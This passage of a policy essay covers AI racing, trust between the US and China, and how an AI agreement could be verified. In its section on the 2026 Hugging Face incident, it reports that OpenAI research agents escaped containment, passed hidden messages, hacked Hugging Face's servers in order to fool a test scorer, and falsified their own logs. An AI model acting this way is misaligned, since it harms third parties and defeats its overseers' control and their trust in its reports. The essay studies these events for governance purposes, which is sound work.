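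Hidden models weaken trust even between firms that have both kept their word. With a hazard of 0.7 and a lag of 0.3, each firm can work out that cheating is the better choice and that the other knows this too. A clean record doesn't restore trust, since a rival that had just begun racing would have one too. A firm that wants to pace could therefore gain by letting outsiders see its unreleased models, for instance through an embedded evaluator.

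Fudenberg and Koh assume that a hidden model brings neither profit nor danger until its developer deploys it, but evidence from 2026 does not support the assumption about danger. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluation organisation METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It judged that the agents could not yet make these deployments highly robust against attempts to stop them.

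Early danger could help or hurt cooperation. A firm that races in secret would face the hazard sooner, which makes cheating less attractive. But its rival would face the hazard too, without knowing it had a reason to respond. Hidden AI models can also speed up a developer's own research, an advantage the formal model leaves out.

The timing of outside checks matters for the same reason. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes assessing a single model at its public release as the current standard and periodically assessing a whole company as more promising. By the time of release, the lag Fudenberg and Koh describe is already over. METR's pilot looked inside companies earlier, but each company could withdraw without public notice and redact non-public information about itself, so rivals could draw only limited reassurance from it.

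### Rivals that might never stop

The calculations so far assume that each firm knows the other will follow its own interests. In a companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (July 2026), Fudenberg and Koh ask what happens when a firm suspects that its rival would never stop, whatever the danger. In this model each firm races until it stops for good, and the danger ends once both have stopped. The lag is now the time a firm takes to learn the good news that its rival has stopped.

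When news travels slowly, a firm that stops first may wait a long time for its rival to notice. Meanwhile it falls behind and is still exposed to the danger of the rival's work. If the delay is long enough, racing forever is an equilibrium even when the two firms each know the other is rational. If news travels fast enough, that equilibrium disappears, and each firm then tries only to be the second to stop.

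Doubt about the rival makes the effect of transparency less simple. In one of the paper's examples, each firm sees only about an 8% chance that the other is rational and might ever stop. The outcome depends on how long the news takes on average:

- Above about 2.3 time units, two rational firms can both stop immediately, although racing forever is an equilibrium too.
- Between about 0.56 and 2.3 units, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster.
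- Below about 0.56 units, it pays to stop first rather than race forever, because a rational rival will soon see and follow.

In the middle range, news travels fast enough that each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped, but too slowly for either to risk stopping first. Modest improvements in monitoring could therefore destroy an arrangement between rivals who deeply distrust each other. This result assumes that firms that stop cannot start again. Firms that can restart lose less by stopping first. Fudenberg and Koh's later model allows restarting but doesn't include firms that never stop. It is still unknown whether partial transparency would also harm a pacing agreement.

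### When knowing a rival's progress adds to the danger

In an older and better-known model, information looks harmful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) describes several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level from 0 to 1 that it can't change later. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

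A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" if another team succeeds. At full enmity, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The chance of disaster depends on what the teams know before they choose. For two teams, the paper's formulas give the following results:

| What each team knows | Full enmity, μ = 2 | Half enmity, μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 50% |
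| Its own capability only | 33% | 78% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

In both columns, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A leader that sees a rival close behind takes fewer precautions so that it can stay ahead, while one with a comfortable lead can be more careful. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when that capability is low. Armstrong and colleagues point out that letting every team see all capabilities can be safer than letting each see only its own, as the right-hand column shows, when enmity is low and skimping on safety makes a big difference to who wins.

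The two models reach different conclusions because their players use information differently. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how capable their rivals are and then each make one choice, so none can respond to what the others do. The first AI also ends the contest, which makes a close rival especially threatening. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep earning profits side by side. Visible progress helps them because each can see if the other breaks its promise and speeds up, and can punish it for doing so.

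Armstrong and colleagues do not recommend secrecy in every case, noting that it can hinder trust and make agreements harder to reach. Together, the models suggest that the effect of sharing information depends on when rivals share it. Rivals who compare capabilities before reaching any agreement may discover that the race is close and speed up. After they have agreed how to respond to a breach, the same information can help sustain the agreement.

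### Two firms and one known hazard

Fudenberg and Koh consider only two firms. A third developer that raced would push capability past safety by itself, so pacing by the other two would no longer keep them safe. In the companion paper, they explain how one result extends to more firms. If every firm sees each stop immediately, the last firm still racing will want to stop too, and the firms that stop before it can count on this. They do not extend their results about lags and distrust this way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also models two players, the United States and China. It claims that its main result holds for more players but leaves the formal treatment to later work.

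Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China, but the players in their model are firms that care only about profit. They note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about the harm a disaster would do to society, as a government presumably would. A state that cares mostly about its relative position resembles a firm with β close to α, which gains almost nothing when both sides advance together. The lower cutoff is then close to zero, so two such states could sustain pacing at a very low hazard if they could see each other's work immediately. But a lead in this model only raises profits, whereas many advocates of racing expect superintelligence to let one side defeat the other.

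Cooperation in the model can also be unsafe. For some parameter values, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which the firms take turns at risky development and both earn more than they would by pacing. The model also fixes the speed of safety research, so developers cannot raise it by spending more or by working on it during a pause.

In practice, the most important assumption may be that both firms know the hazard. Suppose one firm in the worked example believes the hazard is 0.7 and the other believes it is 0.3. The more worried firm would be content to pace. The other would expect 0.435 from racing and 0.4 from pacing, so it would break away even if each firm could see everything the other did.

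## How governments and developers come to believe in the same danger

Two rivals can both fear losing control of AI and still race, because neither can be sure the other is afraid. A worried government has to judge whether its rival is worried too and whether the rival knows that the fear is mutual. The rival may also be exaggerating the danger to get the government to slow down. In the simple trust dilemma, a side holds back only if it sees a better than even chance that the other will. Suppose both governments are afraid, but each sees only a 70% chance that the other is, and a 70% chance that a frightened rival would recognise the fear as mutual and hold back. Each then sees a 49% chance (0.7 × 0.7) that the other will hold back, so both race.

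Incidents are the most direct way to raise those percentages, since both governments can look at the same event.

### The Hugging Face incident

In May 2026 OpenAI began training several research models that it did not intend to release. Many of the agents in this training were supposed to work alone and without the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they found a way to leave each other messages in an internal service for installing software, then used the same service to get online. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. On 4 July the agents' activity brought the service down, but the leaders who dealt with the outage did not understand the significance of what the team had noticed. Engineers rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and cybersecurity tests resumed.

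The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a hidden string. Of these, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some were impossible because of design mistakes. OpenAI gave some agents a very large reasoning budget and left off many of the safeguards it puts on its public products. On 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible exercise set up a new message board and asked for help.

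METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened next. Two of the investigators were from METR and one was from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems. About 1,200 agents joined the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

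Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden strings without doing the exercises. But they had read a paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained each string. METR found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the records it evaluated. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how the agents had obtained the strings, so the attack did not raise their scores.

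The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, then carried on. One hesitated until another agent posted the word "GO". Others refused to take part, and some of those tried to stop the transfer of private data. From 13 July the agents also attacked OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster.

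Hugging Face found the intrusion first and announced it on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system. The company did not know which model the system used, and assumed that the attacker had either bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or used a freely downloadable model. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were responsible and said so publicly on 21 July.

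For those five days the loss of control looked like an ordinary crime, because the victim could not tell whether the agents were acting on their own or somebody had sent them. A government whose ministries were attacked this way might well suspect a rival state. It would learn otherwise only if the developer noticed that it had lost control of its agents and said so.

The outside investigation had limits too. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 records, relying heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove any non-public information from their report. They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they said so. They also said they worried that the report might discourage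 other developers from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their wording, though they stood by their findings. An official in Beijing who relied on the report would have to trust both OpenAI and investigators who needed its permission to see and publish the evidence.

### An engineering fault or a warning

The computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures and reveal little about existential risk, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. OpenAI's findings considerably support his view. Its researchers found that adding the software and instructions that surround the public version of ChatGPT could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100, and that OpenAI's current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the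 breach of Hugging Face. According to Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical review, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

But OpenAI had tested the isolated environment, and the agents escaped it by combining previously unknown flaws. OpenAI also found that elaborate cheating and unauthorised messages became more common over a training run that contributed to the main model involved. Weak containment explains how the agents reached Hugging Face, but not why an agent went ahead with an action it had described as out of bounds. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she personally considered the incident a major warning shot, and possibly the last.

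Which of these readings a government accepts affects whether it would want an agreement. A company can repair faulty containment by itself, so a government that agrees with LeCun has little to ask of its rival. If the usual training methods produce agents that cheat, every developer that uses them has the same problem, including developers in the rival country. The July incident probably would not have happened without both faults.

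OpenAI's own language changed: it called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that its models were reaching a level that "could allow for real loss of control". It paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards models for completing tasks, on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. But OpenAI attributes its stronger safeguards partly to the capabilities of Astra, its next model, so the incident may not explain all of the delay.

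An effect on the US government is harder to find. In June, before the incident, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent named China getting ahead as the biggest risk (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). He still held this view on 8 September, seven weeks after OpenAI's admission, when he said, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this" (The Straits Times, *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*). He added, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause" (NDTV Profit, *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*). Stronger evidence of the danger would not necessarily change this belief, because it is about what China will do.

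State officials reacted more directly. Fifteen state attorneys general asked OpenAI for more details, and Alabama's issued a subpoena, CyberScoop reported.

By 10 November Bessent was talking about guarding against shared risks. This change in tone can't be credited to the Hugging Face incident alone, because by then the heads of several developers had called for a slowdown, further incidents had come to light and Trump had met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. Both governments had also been worried about Anthropic's Mythos since May.

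In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also broken into real systems during pre-release tests, Axios reported. These admissions make it harder to blame one careless company, although they could mean that several companies were careless in the same way. According to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, later intrusions by OpenAI agents into an Australian government portal and several American government websites drew attention to unsupervised agents. The Brazilian magazine did not attribute that connection to either government.

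### How far experts agree

Governments may interpret the same incident differently, so they also need experts whom both sides trust. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which has an internationally nominated advisory panel, comes closest to a shared official assessment, but its reassuring judgement on loss of control came five months before the attack on Hugging Face. A periodic review can give governments common terms for discussing an incident, but it may be out of date when one happens.

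Rendall and colleagues report that, in the 2023 survey of AI researchers that Aarne and Petrie used, 40% of respondents saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. The median estimate for extinction-level outcomes was much lower, at 5% or more, but the two results are compatible because people might still stop a power-seeking AI.

A 5% risk is also well below the 25% needed to turn the first payoff table into a trust dilemma, so a government that adopted the median researcher's estimate would still have reason to race unless something else made racing less attractive. The respondents answered about three years before the incidents of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

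In October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed an open letter asking for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious security incidents, CNA reported. They wanted developers to keep frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first, and argued that voluntary commitments were not enough. The signatories avoided the question of how likely extinction is.

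LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. But his diagnosis of engineering failures is compatible with much of the letter, since stricter containment is a natural remedy for them. Scientists may find it easier to agree on precautions than on the ultimate danger. However, the number of signatures doesn't show what proportion of the field agrees. Governments can also accept the diagnosis without wanting a new institution. Days before the letter appeared, the European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the bloc's existing AI law was enough to deal with rogue systems.

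### How an idea crosses between rivals

In *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992), the political scientist Emanuel Adler explained how American and Soviet leaders came to share the idea of nuclear arms control. No two nuclear powers had fought a nuclear war, and even the Cuban missile crisis had stopped short of one, so leaders had to rely on theories and models supplied by a community of American strategists and scientists. They argued that enemies had a common interest in avoiding a war neither wanted, and that some weapons made such a war more likely.

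The experts first agreed on the idea among themselves. Some of them then advised or joined the US government, which adopted it as policy. Soviet experts and officials encountered the idea at scientific meetings and in negotiations, and both governments wrote it into a treaty in 1972. Adler calls such a group of experts an "epistemic community", whose members share beliefs about cause and effect and about what policy should achieve.

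Yoshua Bengio, UC Berkeley's Stuart Russell, and the Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin started the International Dialogues on AI Safety in 2023. Yao has taught some of China's most successful technology entrepreneurs, according to Fortune (2024). After one dialogue, the scientists met senior Chinese officials and company executives, according to *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*. Because Chinese scientists helped found the dialogues, the fear of losing control of AI does not reach Beijing purely as an American idea.

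The fifth dialogue, held in London in April 2026, produced a joint statement on AI-driven attacks. Its signatories warned that groups with limited technical skill could acquire some state-level methods of cyberattack within a year, according to *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a notice from AIR, an institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The two governments can share this fear of misuse by outsiders without either having to admit that its own developers might lose control.

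The nuclear precedent is less encouraging in other ways. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, whereas private companies lead in AI. Persuading officials may therefore not be enough. Nuclear inspectors could also take physical measurements that experts on both sides accepted, while no method of looking inside an AI model yet produces evidence that would convince all AI experts. Adler's strategists had about twelve years to spread their ideas, from the main American studies of arms control around 1960 to the 1972 treaty, whereas only a few months separate generations of AI models.

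### What officials mean by human control

In November 2026 American and Chinese leaders described the danger in similar words. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes Bessent, who said he expected the two countries to compare methods for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". Nine days later Xi said the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control at all times, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, cited by Veja.

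Either phrase could refer to several dangers, such as a weapon operating without a human in charge or an AI agent escaping its developer. Neither official said what would count as a loss of control, so the similar wording is weak evidence that the two governments fear the same thing.

Their other statements differed. Trump told the same gathering of Asia-Pacific leaders that AI was almost entirely positive but needed care, and that the United States would oppose "globalist" regulation of it. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote a longer warning in the official magazine *China Cyberspace*. Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them 'fearmongering'* describes his main concern as political security. Chen warned that foreign actors could use AI to spread false claims about senior officials, steal secrets and attack computer systems, and he named Anthropic's Mythos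 and an OpenAI model as new sources of cyber risk. A government worried about people abroad using American AI against it might prefer to build its own powerful models.

Chen's article appeared at about the same time as Beijing's complaint about fearmongering. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published his essay calling for a global slowdown. Asked about it, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper efforts towards AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). Guo was probably objecting, at least in part, to the portrayal of China as the threat, though out of context he sounds as if he was dismissing the danger of AI. Amodei had also argued that a Chinese lead would threaten the United States, and Mint's version of Guo's remark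 has "threat narratives" in place of "fear-mongering".

### Telling sincere concern from strategic talk

Amodei's essay shows how hard it is for a rival to judge a warning. He wrote that a global slowdown would require cooperation with China, but he also wanted to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). In the same article, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like to Beijing if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power.

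Someone who sincerely feared both uncontrolled AI and Chinese dominance could have written the essay, but so could someone who cared only about keeping China behind and had found a respectable argument for it. Chinese calls for cooperation invite the same suspicion, since Chinese negotiators used the 2024 talks on AI risk to press their case against export controls.

A warning is informative only if a sincere speaker is more likely to give it than an insincere one. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 30% chance that American concern is sincere. If a sincere government would issue a public warning 90% of the time and an insincere one 80% of the time, hearing the warning raises Beijing's estimate only to about 33%. If Washington instead visibly restrains its own companies, which a sincere government would do 40% of the time and an insincere one 5%, the estimate rises to about 77%. These numbers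 are invented, but they illustrate why statements that are easy to make change Beijing's estimate so little.

By this test, a call to restrict a rival's chips is weak evidence of fear of losing control, because the restriction mostly hurts the rival. Chen's article is somewhat better evidence than Guo's remark, since Chen was writing for a Chinese audience and had less reason to bargain with Washington. But it suggests only that Beijing takes misuse and foreign interference seriously.

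The same doubt applies to developers, because a company that warns about its own powerful models is also advertising them. According to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, LeCun in 2025 called Amodei's stance "intellectually dishonest" because Amodei was building the kind of system he warned about. But a developer may build what it fears if it expects others to build it anyway.

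OpenAI's disclosures after the July attack are stronger evidence than its general warnings. Its first admission was perhaps the least revealing, because Hugging Face had already gone to the police and hired forensic specialists, who might have traced the agents anyway. OpenAI risked more by admitting that staff had seen warning signs in late May, because this exposed the company to blame for something outsiders might never have discovered. Still, as Forlini noted, OpenAI did not publish the instructions it had given the agents. It also wrote that its training delays came at "significant cost", but a rival that cannot check this has little reason to be persuaded.

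OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are all American. If Chinese developers disclose nothing comparable, the US government cannot tell whether they had no such incidents, kept them secret or failed to notice them. OpenAI itself took about a week to learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

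## Checking compliance without exposing secrets

Verification, or checking that the other parties keep an agreement, could replace some of this guesswork with evidence. But an inspector who can see enough to detect cheating may also see things worth stealing or attacking. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) call this the transparency-security trade-off and argue that it is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons.

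### When no level of inspection works

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm in secret while another watches it. An agreement is possible only if some level of inspection meets two requirements. Under the transparency requirement, the chance of catching a breach must be high enough that secret arming is not worthwhile. Under the security requirement, inspection must not reveal so much that the watching state would do better to attack, or to arm itself, than to keep the agreement.

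This example uses invented numbers that fit the model's conditions. Two states are dividing something worth 10 in total over the long run. Without an agreement, the watching state attacks immediately. It ends up with 5 and its rival with 3, and the war destroys the other 2. If the rival armed first, it would get 8. In each round, the rival can try to arm, which uses up 0.1 and has a 20% chance of success. Both states value the next round at 90% of the present one. Inspection may also help the watching state plan an attack, in which case the rival loses whatever the watching state gains.

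| What each extra 10 points of detection adds to the value of attacking | Lowest chance of detection that deters cheating | Highest chance that is still safe | Agreement possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 100% | Yes |
| 0.2 | 41% | 56% | Yes |
| 0.3 | 49% | 37% | No |

A state tempted to attack needs a bigger share to stay in the agreement. This leaves less to reward its rival for complying, so the lowest useful level of detection rises.

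Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspection leaks nothing, an agreement is always possible, however quickly the rival could arm and however decisive its weapon would be. A state that spots a breach at once is no worse off than it would have been with no agreement. But the proof assumes that arming only costs money, whereas AI development also earns it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that think the danger is small still race, even when they can see each other's work immediately.

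Iraq shows how the trade-off can mislead the inspecting side. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. Its Special Security Office was responsible both for hiding those programmes and for protecting Saddam Hussein, and he lived in palaces large enough to conceal weapons work. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. Inspections thorough enough to clear Iraq would also have shown Washington how to reach him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide.

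Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They never agreed on limits for aircraft or armies, which would have required inspections. Britain's Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how far its stocks of war material had fallen.

Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they studied account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That is a measure of how much was at stake, but the trade-off may have caused only part of the spending, since talks can fail for several reasons at once. In a later book, Vaynman gives more weight to domestic politics. She argues that a change of leader or social unrest can make an agreement possible, and that states that expect deception may then take a calculated risk on intensive verification.

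A neutral inspector could ease the trade-off by reporting only whether a state had complied. Both sides would have to believe that nobody had infiltrated the inspectors, which Iraq had good reason to doubt. Narrower checks can also help. For the 1987 INF Treaty, American negotiators devised a sensor that could recognise a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the details of permitted ones.

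### Why AI is hard to inspect

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and it determines how closely inspectors need to look. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it determines how many other secrets inspectors might see.

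| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships: agreements rely on spying or restricted inspections |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear fuel production: states accept intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". Satellites moved into it as they became more versatile, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons, and that trying to do so would require inspections that exposed too much.

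AI in general seems to belong in the same category. The same model can plan deliveries for a shop or an army, and a data centre looks the same from outside in either case. Inspectors would need access to the system's inner workings to tell the difference, which could expose secrets about the many other weapons and products that may run similar algorithms. Vaynman and Volpe therefore expect attempts to limit military AI to fail. This is a prediction from their theory, since the 24 technologies they studied are all weapons or the vehicles that carry them and do not include AI.

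### Are very large training runs easier to control?

Katzke and Futerman accept that general controls on AI would probably fail, but argue that states could control the development of superintelligence. Building it with current methods would require the very largest data centres, which are hard to hide and easy to tell apart from those used for most civilian AI. No economy depends on superintelligence yet. States could also keep their biggest training clusters away from the computers that run military AI, so that inspectors would see fewer unrelated secrets. Katzke and Futerman add that governments should be willing to risk some leaks if the alternative is a catastrophic race.

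A cap on training compute makes the argument stronger, because inspectors do not have to work out what a model is for. Coe and Vaynman mention that the interwar powers could similarly have banned all motor vehicles, civilian as well as military. Such a ban would have been easier to check but would have hurt the economy. A compute cap also forbids large civilian runs along with dangerous ones.

Finding a large data centre is easier than proving what happens inside it, since the same chips can train a new model or run an old one. Vaynman and Volpe cite an American official who described a similar problem with nuclear plants in 1967, arguing that outsiders could often locate a plant but could rarely tell what it was doing without an inspection. Inspecting a data centre could expose a developer's training methods, which may be its most valuable secrets, and moving military computers elsewhere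 would not protect them. Although superintelligence is not part of the economy, a company might train its next commercial product on the cluster that inspectors want to see.

Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that their case would weaken if developers could spread training across many sites or needed far less compute. Their claim is therefore convincing as long as dangerous training has to be enormous, and it is more convincing about locating the sites than about checking what developers do there.

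### What inspectors could check

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 combines several methods, starting with chip supply records. To compile them, officials would track new chips from the factory and search for those already sold. The records would show how much computing power each country had and roughly where it was, but they would also reveal who was buying chips and how quickly a rival was expanding. They would miss smuggled chips and would not show what the recorded chips were being used for. Scher and colleagues do not trust voluntary declarations of existing stock, because each government would assume that the other was hiding some.

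Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips in the monitored facilities that house all but the smallest clusters, so they could tell whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones. They would also check that mid-sized training runs used only methods from an approved list. These inspections would reveal more about how chips are used than any other check, but inspectors would also see how a developer trains its models, and they might learn enough about the building to help someone sabotage it.

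Inspections of registered facilities would not uncover secret ones, so the draft also provides for challenge inspections. The treaty's Executive Council must approve these by consensus, which appears to let either the United States or China block an inspection of its own sites and leave the other to rely on its intelligence agencies.

Governments can use satellite images and power consumption data to check compliance with little risk of exposing secrets, because they can often collect both without a rival's cooperation and the data show little of what goes on indoors. These sources can reveal a large data centre under construction, and thermal images can suggest that one is operating. But they do not reliably distinguish training from other heavy computing, and they may miss a small cluster.

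A chip that reported its own use could, in principle, prove that a training run had stayed below a limit without exposing the developer's code or data. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses how rival states might trust the secure processor that would do the reporting. Each side would worry that the other had hidden a weakness in the design, as some people suspect the US National Security Agency did with two encryption standards. One solution is to fit two processors, one made by each bloc, and lock the device if their outputs differ.

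Someone could also tamper with devices at the factory. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors closely examine one in every thousand finished devices, chosen at random. If someone tampered with 1,000 devices, inspectors would have a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of picking at least one. With 100 tampered devices the chance falls below 10%, and with 16 it is under 2%. Sampling would therefore work better against a secret training project, which needs many chips, than against the theft of a finished model, for which one compromised device might be enough.

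Interviews and whistleblowers can expose secret research, which leaves little trace in chip records. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so inspectors would have a manageable number to interview. An embedded evaluator might also hear of a breach from researchers. But a researcher who talks freely may give away military or commercial secrets too, and one who fears punishment may lie or keep quiet. Inspectors can't count on someone defecting, either. Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme until Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family dispute, according to Coe and Vaynman.

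### Tools that exist and tools that don't

Governments already have many of the basic tools in 2026. They use satellites and intelligence agencies to watch each other, they control exports of sensitive technology, and they have decades of experience with nuclear inspections. But they have no agreement that lets them use these tools on each other's data centres and chip factories.

The hardware is less ready. Chipmakers build security modules into their products, and open-source projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra offer designs that outsiders can examine. But Aarne and Petrie warn that most commercial designs are not meant to withstand a determined government, and the complete system they describe was still a proposal in April 2025. Seven months later, Scher and colleagues judged remote attestation, which lets a distant inspector verify what a chip is running, to be in its early stages.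 They add that inspectors would still need to find existing chips, because an owner could decline to install the software update. Unless the technology has advanced unusually fast since then, an agreement signed now would have to rely on on-site inspectors.

### How long a hidden cluster would take

The draft treaty limits new training and also bans using more than 10²³ operations to further train an existing model. It leaves clusters of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored, so somebody could try to break any of these limits in an ordinary building.

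One H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second at the 16-bit precision the draft uses, so 16 of them can perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶. Dividing each limit by this rate gives the time the cluster would need. Training seldom keeps chips fully busy, so the last column assumes half the maximum speed.

| Limit | Operations | Time at full speed | Time at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New training needs approval | 10²² | 7 days | 15 days |
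| Ban on further training of an existing model | 10²³ | 73 days | 146 days |
| Ban on new training | 10²⁴ | 2 years | 4 years |

Four years is a serious obstacle to training a large model from scratch. The limit on further training is much weaker, because anyone with a copy of an existing model could exceed it in about five months without owning more chips than the draft allows. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers would roughly halve all these times.

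A cheat could also link several small clusters. Ten of them would cost about $5 million at 2025 prices and could reach 10²⁴ operations in about five months at half speed, if passing data between sites caused no delay. The draft forbids such links and limits each cluster's memory to make linking less practical. Inspectors would still have to find ten small sites that they had little reason to suspect.

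### When training compute stops measuring the danger

The hidden cluster becomes more dangerous as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall by two-thirds each year. If this continued, the same 16 chips would need less time each year to match what 10²⁴ operations can achieve today.

| Years of progress | Operations needed | Time for 16 chips at half speed |
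|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 4 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 16 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 5 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 54 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 18 days |

A cheat would finish soonest by waiting about 16 months for better methods and then training for 11, which takes 27 months in total instead of four years. Methods can also improve suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2. Another such discovery, which might come without warning, would reduce the hidden cluster's four years to less than seven months.

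Negotiators could lower the limits to keep up, but if the largest unmonitored cluster shrank by the same factor each year, it would fall from 16 chips to about five after one year and less than one after three. Inspectors would then have to monitor individual computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable even if it were possible. Their proposed restrictions on research would slow algorithmic progress but also make the agreement depend on interviews and intelligence, which are less reliable than counting chips.

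The draft lets the head of its technical body change the limits immediately in an emergency. After 30 days, the change lapses unless the United States and China both approve it.

Since OpenAI released its o-series models, developers have also improved results by giving a model more computing power while it works on an answer. This does not change the model's weights, so it does not count towards the draft's training limits. Scher and colleagues recognise this gap and want governments to stop before anyone trains a model that is dangerous to run, because limits on running models would need more invasive checks.

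A ban on new training may already be too late, because it would leave existing models in use, including Anthropic's Mythos, which has alarmed both governments. To control these models, inspectors might have to see what users were asking them to do, which would expose far more private information than a count of operations would.

A system can also change purpose after inspectors have approved it. A model that finds software flaws for the owner to fix can find the same flaws for an attacker. The limit on further training doesn't prevent this, because new instructions or software tools can redirect the model without retraining it. A data centre can switch from running models to training them just as easily, so a single visit gives inspectors little evidence of what it will be doing a week later.

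For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest agreements about behaviour instead of capabilities. Two governments might promise, for example, not to let AI agents attack each other's hospitals. They could judge compliance by what happened to the hospitals, without opening their data centres. Vaynman and Volpe admit that a state could respond to a breach only after the damage was done. Governments might accept that risk for a cyberattack they could recover from, but not for an irreversible loss of control.

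## Unequal positions, enforcement and exit

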